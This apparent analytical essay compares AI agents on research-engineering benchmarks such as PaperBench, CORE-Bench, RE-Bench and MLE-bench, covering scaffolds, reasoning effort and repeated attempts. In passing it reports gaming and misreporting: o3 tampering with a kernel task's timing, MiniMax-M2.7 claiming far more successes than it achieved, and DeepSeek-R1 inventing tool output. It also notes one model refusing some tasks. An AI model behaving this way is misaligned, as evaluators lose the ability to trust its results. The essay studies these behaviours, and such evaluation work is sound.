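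The code score is also the least reliable of the three. The team compared the verdicts of the grader, o3-mini, with those of human experts on five partial replications. They measured agreement with F1, which falls when criteria are wrongly passed or wrongly failed and equals 1 when there are no errors. The grader scored 0.94 on results and 0.82 on execution, but only 0.72 on code, where it has to judge correctness by reading. The same grader marked both of o1's scaffolds, so its errors are unlikely to have created the 24-point gap between them, but they leave some doubt about how much of the code would have worked.

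When Starace and colleagues gave o1 36 hours instead of 12, its score rose by only 1.6 points, to 26.0%. Execution credit rose to 7.4% and results to 1.4%, so o1 may have used some of the extra day to run the code it had written. On four papers, the team graded o1's work at intervals and found that it mostly stopped improving after the first hour. If that holds for the other papers, o1 got most of its benefit from IterativeAgent within an hour. That would mean o1 often quit in less than an hour under BasicAgent, unless IterativeAgent's step-by-step prompts helped more than the extra time did.

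Eight participants made three independent attempts at each of those four papers, and only the best attempt at each continued past the first week. o1 was ahead in the early hours, but the participants overtook it after about 24 hours, much as METR had found on RE-Bench. On the three papers where the human attempts lasted 48 hours, the participants scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%. Taking the best of three attempts favours the humans, who could also use assistants such as ChatGPT. Even so, they earned only 20.4% of the execution credit and 8.9% of the credit for results. A low score for results is therefore partly due to how long such experiments take to get right, and o1's zero looks less damning when compared with the humans' 8.9%.

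### Newer models on PaperBench

Since then, agents have become much better at running code, but they are still weakest at matching a paper's results. Most of the evidence comes from other benchmarks, because OpenAI's later PaperBench figures are only totals.

For those figures, OpenAI uses ten of the 20 papers, chosen because they need less than 10 GB of outside data, and gives the agent no web access. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a review by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the scores as 24% for GPT-5, 34% for GPT-5.1 and 40% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out in November 2025 and ran at extra high effort. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored one point less than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but at high effort, which is one setting lower. GPT-5.2-Codex, run at extra high effort, then scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model.

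As with the later MLE-bench entries, the rise from 24% to 40% only compares reasoning models with one another. The papers and conditions also differ too much for a direct comparison with o1's 24.4%. If code also carries a little over half of the weight in these ten papers, an agent could reach 40% by earning about three quarters of the code credit without running any experiments. The participants with PhDs earned about that much for code. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could have matched their code score while running very little, or it could have written less code and run more experiments.

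### Running code that others wrote

CORE-Bench tests execution more directly. In its hardest version, the agent gets a published paper's code and data with a README file, but no other setup instructions. It has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues point out in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) that the benchmark's 90 papers come from a website that hosts projects already known to run, which makes the benchmark easier than reproduction usually is.

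In 2025, reasoning models had no clear advantage even here. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared models on 45 of the papers using CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold. GPT-4.1, a standard model, scored 33.3%, ahead of the reasoning models GPT-5 (26.7%) and o3 (24.4%), both at medium effort. DeepSeek-V3, also a standard model, scored 17.8%, compared with 6.7% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. More reasoning seemed to help o4-mini, which solved 8 of the 45 tasks at low effort and 12 at high effort, but a difference that small could be chance.

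By mid-2026 the best agents could solve nearly every task in the benchmark. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected errors in the benchmark, removed shortcuts such as answers already present in the files, and ended up with 39 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them with extended reasoning off. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold, solved 36 at low effort, 37 at medium, and 38 at both high and extra high. Low effort left only three tasks unsolved, so higher effort had little room to improve the score.

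The choice of scaffold mattered far more. At medium effort, GPT-5.4 solved 37 tasks in Codex CLI but only 20 in CORE-Agent, where Opus 4.6 had a perfect score. Changing the scaffold also reversed the order of o1 and Claude on PaperBench. These results make the 2025 ranking less reliable, because CORE-Agent may have suited GPT-4.1 better than o3.

Nadgir and colleagues sorted 56 failures by cause. In 18, the agent computed the wrong quantity. In 14, it ran out of time while trying one failed repair after another, and in 7 it gave up without an answer. None of those 7 happened in Codex CLI or Claude Code, the scaffolds that OpenAI and Anthropic develop for their own models. Giving up was common in early 2025, but by the time of this study it had become rarer than persisting with a repair that wasn't working.

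### Getting the right result

Agents in CORE-Bench start from working code. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) varied how much the agent was given at the start. For each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, the agent had to run an experiment itself and reproduce one chosen number within a set tolerance. Four models attempted each paper once.

| What the authors released | Best agent's success rate |
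|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| Data only | 15% |

Across all four agents, 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. All four did worst on the data-only group, which is the closest to PaperBench, succeeding in 13 of 132 attempts. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the strongest agents of 2026 would probably do better. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but missed the target. Some of those misses may come from random variation or different hardware, since nobody repeated the experiments by hand on the same machines.

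Early stopping also persisted. Failed attempts used 29% of their GPU budget on average. For the papers with the largest budget, 96 GPU-hours, agents used 6.2% of it and succeeded once in 48 attempts. Unused GPU time is an imperfect sign of quitting, because an agent that is struggling to install software uses no GPU time either. But the most common mistake, made in 63 attempts, was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, and an agent that doesn't check its work has little reason to continue. MiniMax-M2.7 reported success 43 times, but the grader confirmed only 10 of its attempts. Forcing such an agent to work longer, as IterativeAgent did with o1, might achieve little unless the agent also learned to check its work.

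*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests stronger models. It comes from a different team than PaperBench and covers other sciences, including photonics, chemistry and robotics. In each of its 93 tasks, the agent gets a paper, a specification of what to measure, and the simulation software that specialists use. As in PaperBench, the graders rerun each submission from scratch. Ten combinations of model and scaffold, all at their maximum reasoning setting, averaged 62.7% for setting up the scientific model, 61.8% for running it and 42.9% for validation, which covers the analysis and whether the numbers support the paper's claim.

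Execution scores were therefore similar to setup scores here, whereas o1 scored 43.3% for code and 4.5% for execution. Some of that difference comes from the specification and ready-made software rather than from progress. Validation scores were still lower. Of 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both setup and execution, only 53 passed 90% overall, the threshold for a full reproduction. On a task about coupling light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit for execution but 41.9% for validation.

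Models that took more turns did not generally score higher. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 59.1%, and averaged 349 turns per task, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 45.5% with 373. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 58.2% with only 113, although another Claude model, Opus 5, did the 12% of tasks that Fable refused. Wu and colleagues suggest that accurate early decisions may matter more than the number of turns, since an agent that sets up the wrong experiment can spend hundreds of turns running it.

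## Use of long time limits in research engineering

On PaperBench, o1 gained little after its first hour of work. On RE-Bench, METR compared agents with human experts at time budgets from two to 32 hours. In the first comparison, from November 2024, the best agents were ahead of the experts at two hours but far behind at 32. Reasoning models did not immediately close that gap. o1 overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet only with a scaffold designed for it, and DeepSeek-R1 did barely better than DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was succeeding in almost every run.

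### One environment in detail

RE-Bench has seven environments, each a machine with a research problem on it. In two of them, the agent makes a fine-tuning script run faster or writes a fast GPU kernel (a small program that runs directly on the chip). In others, it repairs a model with scrambled word representations, trains GPT-2 to answer questions, builds a scaffold for an older model, or uses small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one.

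The seventh task is to build a masked language model, which fills in missing words, without using division or exponentiation. In the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, explained that restrictions like these stop a model from reproducing a solution it has memorised.

The ban rules out the standard design, the transformer. A transformer decides how much each word should draw on every other word by turning raw scores s into weights w:

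wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

This makes all the weights positive and has them add up to one. Other layers also divide, to keep the numbers inside the network in a steady range. If the agent deletes these steps, the numbers may grow until training fails. It could instead replace the exponential with a function that sets negative scores to zero, and multiply by a small constant rather than divide. An agent can think of several such substitutes in a minute, but it is much harder to work out on paper which of them trains well, so the agent has to run them.

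METR places every result on a scale where the starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution, written in advance, scores 1:

normalised score = (result − start) / (reference − start)

Suppose, as an invented example, that the starting model has a loss of 7 and the reference has a loss of 4. An agent that reaches 5 scores (5 − 7) / (4 − 7) = 0.67, and one that reaches 3.7 scores 1.1, since agents can score above the reference's 1. METR rescales some of the raw measurements before calculating the score. Small improvements count, so an agent can always gain from another hour.

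The 61 experts came from graduate programmes, METR's professional networks and its job applicants. METR matched them to problems in their own areas and let them use language models. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of their 71 eight-hour attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%.

### Two, eight and 32 hours

With two hours per environment, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the best agent with 32. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with METR's Neev Parikh, puts the leading models between the 10th and 40th percentile of the experts at eight hours.

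The two leading models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, both scored higher when METR split their time budget into shorter runs and kept the best result than when they worked in one continuous run. Claude did best with half-hour runs and o1-preview with two-hour runs, so a 32-hour budget meant 64 attempts by Claude or 16 by o1-preview. The models also used different scaffolds, which could easily account for the difference in run length. o1-preview ran in AIDE, which keeps an organized record of scripts and scores, while Claude ran in Modular, a simpler general-purpose scaffold. The result is therefore weak evidence that reasoning training helps a model stay productive for longer.

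Agents did well with a two-hour limit because they could write and test solutions more than ten times as quickly as the experts, who had to read unfamiliar code before they could change anything. One agent wrote a faster kernel than any of the experts did.

The experts' advantage at eight hours probably comes from carrying what they learned into the next experiment. Someone who finds out in hour two that a substitute for the exponential makes training unstable can use that in hour six. An agent given sixteen separate half-hour runs may make the same discovery in each one, because nothing it learns carries over. Each run is also too short for a three-hour training job.

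METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) had no human attempts longer than eight hours, so its 32-hour human figure is the best of four eight-hour attempts by different experts. The gain from eight hours to 32 therefore reflects differences between people rather than the benefit of working longer. Four experts probably try four approaches, whereas 64 copies of one model may mostly try the same one. If so, the experts' lead at 32 hours comes largely from exploring more approaches.

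The two-hour comparison also has a weakness, because METR asked the experts for both a good score within two hours and the best possible score by eight. METR acknowledges that pursuing both goals may have lowered both scores. Experts given only two hours might have skipped the groundwork for later hours and scored higher.

### A scaffold made for o1

METR tested o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini in September 2024 and found that neither outperformed the best public model. METR declined to say how much more they might be able to do. The models reasoned and planned well and improved substantially after minor changes to the scaffold, but they still often failed in ways that looked fixable.

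In December 2024, o1's score on METR's broader set of tasks also depended on the scaffold. With the standard scaffolds, o1 scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR then designed a scaffold around o1's strengths and weaknesses, and o1, with the same weights, scored about as well as human experts given two hours per task.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' AI safety institutes, tested an early version of o1 and found problems with its tool calls and output formatting. They adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. A model can choose the right command and still fail if the scaffold can't parse its output. This probably explains part of why some early reasoning models did poorly as agents, including o3-mini in its first PaperBench runs.

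METR's data list Claude 3.5 Sonnet under Modular, so Claude might also have gained from a scaffold of its own. o1 was therefore not necessarily better than Claude at the work all along.

The two-hour figure is also easy to confuse with the time horizon, a later METR measure, which METR puts at 39 minutes for the same tailored o1. The two-hour figure compared o1's performance across the whole set with that of people given two hours per task. The time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

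### Why DeepSeek-R1 gained so little

METR tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 about a month apart, using AIDE and half-hour runs for both. V3 reached the 24th percentile of the experts with 8 hours per task, and R1 reached the 28th with 16 hours. Each model needed about 16 hours to match o1's performance with one hour.

R1 clearly outperformed V3 on shorter programming problems. METR notes that it beat V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 38 on Codeforces, both collections of contest-style problems. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix bugs in real software projects, the difference was only seven points. R1's advantage was smaller when the work depended more on existing code and on what happens when that code runs.

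METR doubts that R1 did poorly because it was slow, even though it writes a great deal before it acts and the runs were short. R1 divided its time between writing and running commands in much the same way as other models. Judging by the logs, poor debugging is a more likely cause. R1 failed to repair its own code over several attempts, and METR thought it might have done better by starting again. It sometimes made up the output of a tool it had not called. It also had no way to cut its reasoning short, even when told that its token budget was nearly used up.

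Poor debugging is especially harmful in AIDE, because AIDE repairs broken scripts before it improves working ones, and those repairs can take half an hour. METR suspected that R1 lacked training for agent work. I think the logs fit that explanation better than a general limit on reasoning, because repairing code requires learning from the output of the last attempt, and R1 sometimes made up that output instead.

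The percentiles make the comparison look more precise than it is. A 16-hour score is the best of 32 half-hour runs, but METR says only that it ran R1 at least seven times on each task, and it ran V3 five times. One lucky run could affect much of either curve. METR left out the scaling-law environment, where the agent predicts good settings for a large training run, for a related reason. Models often did well there by guessing numbers that happened to be right. Keeping the best of many runs rewards lucky guesses, even though no single agent would have thought to try different numbers.

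The two models were also close on METR's broader set of tasks, at 35 minutes for R1 and 33 for V3, although R1 could use up to eight million tokens per run and V3 only two million. The scaffold, Triframe, may have hidden part of the benefit of reasoning. At every step, Triframe prompts the model to write a plan, then to propose three commands using the plan and three without using it. The model rates all six commands twice on a scale from −2 to 2, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average. Even a standard model in Triframe therefore plans and compares options before it acts. In June 2025, METR measured the pair again with a different version of the tasks and got 27 minutes for R1 and 18 for V3. This difference was larger but well within the margins of error.

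### o3 on the broad suite and on RE-Bench

In METR's April 2025 report on o3 and o4-mini, o3 had the longest time horizon of any public model but scored below several older models on RE-Bench.

The two results come from different numbers of tasks. Kwa and colleagues calculate time horizons from RE-Bench, a larger collection called HCAST, and 66 short tasks. In METR's June 2025 evaluation, HCAST and RE-Bench together had 131 tasks, so RE-Bench's seven made up about 5% of them. The RE-Bench chart for o3 used only five. With five tasks, raising one score by 1.0 raises the average by 0.2, nearly a third of the experts' eight-hour average of 0.64. o4-mini did well in the same chart largely because of one task, the GPU kernel.

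Reward hacking also lowered o3's score. According to the o3 and o4-mini system card (OpenAI, 2025), METR caught o3 tampering with the timing of the kernel task in 5 of 24 runs, and METR scores successful hacks as zero. Across all of METR's tasks, the rate of reward hacking was about 1%. A third possibility is that o3's training tasks resembled HCAST more than RE-Bench, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

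There may be less to explain than the chart suggested. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is how long the task takes people, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the result is 50%. METR also publishes the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, and this fixes b. For o3, h is 92 minutes and the 80% length is 20 minutes, so b is about 0.92. At eight hours, the length of the human attempts on RE-Bench, the formula gives 18%.

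Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* gives the success rates in METR's logs, where each run either passes a threshold or fails. o3 passed in 19% of runs. The table makes the same comparison for other models, using predictions calculated from METR's published horizons.

| Model | Type | Time horizon in minutes (confidence interval) | Predicted success at eight hours | Success on RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
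| GPT-4o | Standard | 9 (4–18) | 4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Standard | 18 (9–35) | 5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Standard | 29 (13–58) | 11% | 9% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 22 (11–40) | 6% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 27 (14–51) | 10% | 5% |
| o1, tailored scaffold | Reasoning | 39 (18–82) | 14% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning optional | 54 (28–89) | 9% | 3% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 78 (35–152) | 18% | 18% |
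| o3 | Reasoning | 92 (46–169) | 18% | 19% |

On this measure, o3 did about as well on RE-Bench as its time horizon implies, while most earlier models did worse than theirs imply. The agreement for o3 is partly circular, because RE-Bench tasks help determine the long end of the curve. Still, o3 scored well ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on this measure, even though o3's average in the April chart was poor. Scoring whether a model passes a threshold measures something different from averaging its partial progress, and with so few tasks, the choice between them can reverse a ranking.

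The table also shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet passing more often than the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the rates are simple averages over runs, they are 7 successes in 76 runs and 3 in 89. I would not conclude from this that the newer model was worse at research engineering. The confidence intervals for the time horizons are wide as well, and those of o1 and o3 overlap.

Larger token budgets probably explain little of o3's longer time horizon. o3 and o4-mini could use 16 million tokens per run on HCAST, compared with two million for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, a METR employee said that METR had chosen two million because agents stopped improving well before that point, but that the choice might by then be out of date. METR also expected that neither DeepSeek model would benefit much from a higher limit.

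Longer time horizons did not make the agents dependable. At 50% reliability, o3 could handle tasks that take people 92 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could handle tasks that take 54. At 80% reliability, these figures fell to 20 and 15 minutes, a much smaller difference. The 80% figures matter more than the 50% ones for a research project with several consecutive steps.

### From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6

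Time horizons kept growing after o3. In November 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and described this as an improvement over GPT-5 in line with the existing trend. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls Time Horizon 1.1. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a summary posted that month, the change raised the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. It also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

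RE-Bench success rates rose over the same period, but much less evenly:

| Model | Success on RE-Bench |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Grok 4 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

The figure for Opus 4.6 is consistent with a single failure in 39 runs. A pass/fail version of RE-Bench can no longer measure improvement in a model at that level. The original scale might still measure it, since a solution can score well above 1. It would also show whether agents now keep improving through the eighth hour, as the experts did. A pass rate can't show this because an agent that clears the threshold in 40 minutes and then stops gets the same credit as one that keeps working.

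The OpenAI results are harder to explain. Each OpenAI model after GPT-5 passed less often than GPT-5, even though METR estimated a longer time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max than for GPT-5. I doubt that the later models were worse at research engineering. With seven tasks, such a pattern could come from differences in scaffolds, a few environments that suit one family of models, or runs that METR scored as zero for cheating.

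These rates also don't show how much of the rise came from reasoning. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from late 2025, passed in 5% of its runs, no more than DeepSeek-R1 and less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a standard model from the year before. At the top of the table, the most informative test would be to run Opus 4.6 on the same seven environments with extended reasoning off, the setting in which it solved every CORE-Bench task.

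## Repeated attempts as a substitute for reasoning

An experimenter can spend more computation on a model by running it repeatedly instead of making it reason longer. On MLE-bench, six attempts by GPT-4o earned about as many medals as one by o1-preview. This assumes that someone with the test answers picks the best of the six. The extra attempts seem to have helped mostly in contests that GPT-4o could already win fairly often.

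### Six attempts against one

Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o 36 times and o1-preview 16 times on each contest, both in AIDE. From these runs they estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts wins a medal. If c of the n runs at a contest won a medal, the estimate is

pass@k = average over contests of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no winning run. Suppose GPT-4o won a medal in 3 of its 36 runs at some contest. A random six of the 36 would miss all three winners 57% of the time, so pass@6 for that contest is 43%.

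GPT-4o's medal rate rose from 8.7% with one attempt to 17.0% with six, about the same as o1-preview's 16.9% with one attempt. With eight attempts, o1-preview reached 34.1%.

Doubling the score is a poor return on six times the work. If every contest were equally hard and the runs were independent, six attempts by GPT-4o would have reached

1 − (1 − 0.087)⁶ ≈ 42%

By the same formula, o1-preview would have reached 77% with eight attempts. Both models fell far short because the contests vary in difficulty. Many of the extra attempts went to contests the model would have won anyway or had almost no chance of winning.

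A crude calculation shows how much the chance of a medal may have varied between contests. Suppose GPT-4o wins a medal half the time in 13 of the 75 contests and never in the other 62. On average, it would then win medals in 8.7% of contests with one attempt and 17.1% with six, almost exactly what Chan and colleagues measured. For o1-preview, assuming a win rate just under one half in 26 contests gives 17.0% with one attempt and 34.5% with eight, also close to the measured results. Under these assumptions, o1-preview could win medals in twice as many contests as GPT-4o but was no more likely to win one on each attempt in those contests. Because GPT-4o could win medals in only 13 contests, no number of attempts would let it match eight by o1-preview.

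The real contests can't divide so neatly, because both models' scores kept rising as Chan and colleagues allowed more attempts. GPT-4o must have had a small chance of a medal in some of the 62 "impossible" contests. But with a 1% chance per attempt, an agent needs 69 attempts to have an even chance of winning at least one medal, and each attempt can take 24 hours.

### Choosing the best attempt without the answers

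Identifying which of the k runs won a medal requires the test answers. Someone with six submission files and no test answers has to choose one, usually by validation score. Best-of-k chosen this way can at most equal pass@k, and it falls below whenever the validation score favours a file that won no medal over one that did. GPT-4o's pass@6 of 17.0% is therefore an upper limit on what six attempts would have achieved in practice.

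The same problem arises within a single AIDE run, because AIDE has to pick one script from its tree. In a separate experiment, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours per contest and up to 5,000 scripts, and every hour they graded the script AIDE currently ranked best. The number of medals sometimes went down, because AIDE did not reliably pick its best script. More candidates can make this worse, since the highest of 5,000 validation scores is more likely to be inflated by luck than the highest of five.

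A model can introduce further errors when it reads its own scores. METR noticed that DeepSeek-V3 misread its score logs because it often made mistakes in simple arithmetic, such as comparing two decimal numbers.

In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested selection by validation score alongside other ways to use computation. They asked Claude Opus 5 to build prediction models for nine scientific datasets, each from a published study that proposed a deep learning method. They scaled scores much as METR does on RE-Bench, with 0 for a trivial predictor, such as one that always guesses the average, and 1 for the published method. All runs used high reasoning effort, and the agent could not use a GPU or pretrained weights.

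| Use of computation | Mean score | Task documentation |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, script may run for 30 minutes | 0.88 | Redacted |
| One attempt, script may run for 150 minutes | 0.88 | Full |
| Best of five attempts, by validation score | 0.90 | Redacted |
| Ten rounds of revision | 0.92 | Full |
| Five hours of revision, up to 50 rounds | 0.96 | Full |

The scores are hard to compare because, as the documentation column shows, some attempts had full documentation and others had a redacted version. The full version gave the published method's score for most tasks, and in two of the five-hour runs the agent used such scores to estimate its own test result. Only the 30-minute attempt and the best of five had the redacted version, and their scores differ by 0.02. The 150-minute attempt had the full documentation and showed no improvement, so knowing the published score probably doesn't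 help an agent much when it writes a single script. It may help more when the agent can revise its work for five hours. With only nine tasks, none of the differences from the single attempt was statistically significant (the smallest adjusted p-value was 0.16).

### One long run or several short ones

GPT-4o, a standard model, raised its medal rate from 8.7% to 11.8% in 100-hour runs, with many of the medals coming in the first couple of hours. Four separate 24-hour runs would take about as long, and by the crude model above, their pass@4 would be about 16%.

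That result favours starting again over continuing, but the comparison isn't fair because the grader picks the best of the separate runs, while AIDE itself has to pick the best script from a long run. Grading every script in the 100-hour trees would show how much of the difference came from AIDE's choice of script.

More hardware helped GPT-4o even less. It won medals in 9.1% of runs without a GPU and 10.2% with two, both within the sampling error of the 8.7% it achieved with the standard setup. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU.

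Newer models seem to make better use of a long run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, tested three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT models, from Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It compared one run that could use a whole token budget with ten runs that each got a tenth of it, counting the ten as a success if any one succeeded. All six models ran with high reasoning effort, and none of the benchmarks covers machine learning research.

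| Benchmark | Total token budget | One long run | Ten short runs | Budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
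| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Short runs helped most on the first two benchmarks, where the model answers without tools. On the other three, the agent works on a machine and has to make some progress on a task before it can succeed, so ten short runs fell behind until the budget was very large. Machine learning research presumably resembles these three, because an agent has to read the data, write code and train a model before it has any result.

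On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, although that test had only 12 problems. It is therefore doubtful that the 2024 results on MLE-bench and RE-Bench, where splitting the time helped, apply to agents in 2026.

McFadyen and colleagues also raised the token limits well above those in common use. An increase from one million to ten million tokens added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, while an increase from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro. A low limit can therefore understate the ability of a model that needs more tokens, but raising the limit eventually brings little further gain.

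Agents could also submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, they received feedback on whether each answer was right; in the other half, they received only confirmation that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with correctness feedback and 9.3 without it. On Terminal-Bench, it added 12.4 points with feedback and 8.4 without. MLE-bench falls between these two conditions because the agent can compute its own validation score.

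These gains probably overstate what a user would get, because the main analysis counts a run as successful if any of its answers was right. When the team counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, much as AIDE did in its 100-hour runs. A small pilot suggested that having a language model choose the answer could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

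A study by McFadyen and colleagues supports the idea that better models succeed on tasks that older ones rarely solve. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which included a set of cybersecurity tasks, but used significantly fewer tokens per solved task on only four. Sampling more from an older model may therefore be a poor substitute for using a newer one, though these comparisons are between successive reasoning models.

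### Comparisons with less reasoning

GPT-4o needed six attempts to match one by o1-preview, but the two models differ in more than reasoning, so the gap may partly reflect other improvements. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are more closely related, and only R1 is a reasoning model, yet on RE-Bench both needed about 32 half-hour runs to match o1 with one hour. That number therefore measures how far both models were behind o1 as agents, rather than how many extra attempts make up for a lack of reasoning.

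Even that pair is an imperfect comparison. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier version of R1, which had a different base model. V3 may therefore have learned some of R1's behavior, which would shrink the difference between them.

Epoch AI also estimated how much more training computation a standard model would have needed to match a reasoning model. It fitted a curve f that predicts a benchmark score from the computation used to train a standard model, and then read the curve backwards:

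compute-equivalent gain = f⁻¹(reasoning model's score) / standard model's training computation

The gain was about 9 for o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It was roughly 10, with large uncertainty, across the models and the mathematics and science tests that Epoch AI examined. The estimate includes the benefits of both longer answers and reasoning training. It does not cover research tasks, and Epoch AI expects reasoning to help most where answers are easy to check. About a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's wider collection showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

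Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off avoids the problem of differences in training between models. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for several models on mathematics, science and software tasks. The table shows results with no reasoning and with low effort on AIME, a school mathematics competition, and on two agent benchmarks. All figures are percentages, and those for SWE-Bench Pro come from a version that the team corrected to stop agents from looking up the answer.

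| Model | AIME, none | AIME, low | Terminal-Bench, none | Terminal-Bench, low | SWE-Bench Pro, none | SWE-Bench Pro, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 25.3 | 75.7 | 39.3 | 49.4 | 40.9 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 7.3 | 89.7 | 60.7 | 65.2 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 55.3 | 96.7 | 66.3 | 76.4 | 43.2 | 59.1 |
| Inkling | 25.7 | 77.7 | 42.7 | 31.5 | 43.2 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.0 | 96.3 | 65.2 | 56.2 | 56.8 | 54.5 |

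A little reasoning added between 31 and 82 points on AIME but at most 16 on the agent benchmarks, where two of the models did better without it. Many of the smaller differences could be noise, because Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting, with 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench and 44 on SWE-Bench Pro. But noise can't explain why the effect was so much larger on AIME.

This is probably because an agent without reasoning can take more steps. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning set to none and 5.4 at low effort. Each call also reprocessed the growing record of the run, so the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much as those at low effort. A model can't take more steps in a mathematics competition, where it answers in a single response.

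An agent doing machine learning research could also substitute repeated attempts for reasoning, but only while each step takes little time and compute. Making four times as many calls may be practical when each one reads a file or runs a short test, but not when each one starts a three-hour training job. CORE-Bench has many short steps, which may be why Claude Opus 4.6 did not need extended reasoning there.

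Sun and colleagues then tested retries directly, using existing runs on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks. Each policy allowed one retry if the first attempt failed an outside check, and a task counted as a success if either attempt passed.

| Model | Two tries at low effort | One at low, then one at extra high | Two at extra high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8% | 57.1% | 70.6% |
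| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7% | 64.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6% | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% | 59.0% | 64.2% |

Repeated low-effort attempts barely helped GPT-5.6-luna. A low-effort try followed by a retry at extra high effort cost about ten times as much as two low-effort tries, so the same money would have bought about 20 low-effort tries. But four low-effort runs per task solved only five of the 113 tasks between them. The comparison is closer for GPT-5.6-sol. Its mixed policy cost a little over twice as much as two low-effort tries, and four or five low-effort tries might have closed some of the 17-point gap.

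### Whether new attempts try new ideas

Another attempt helps little if it repeats the last one. METR saw DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly take the same failing action within a run. McFadyen and colleagues stopped any run in which the agent gave at least three equivalent answers in a row. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on four of their five benchmarks ended this way, mostly with tokens left in the budget. A larger budget would not have helped those agents unless something also led them to try a different approach.

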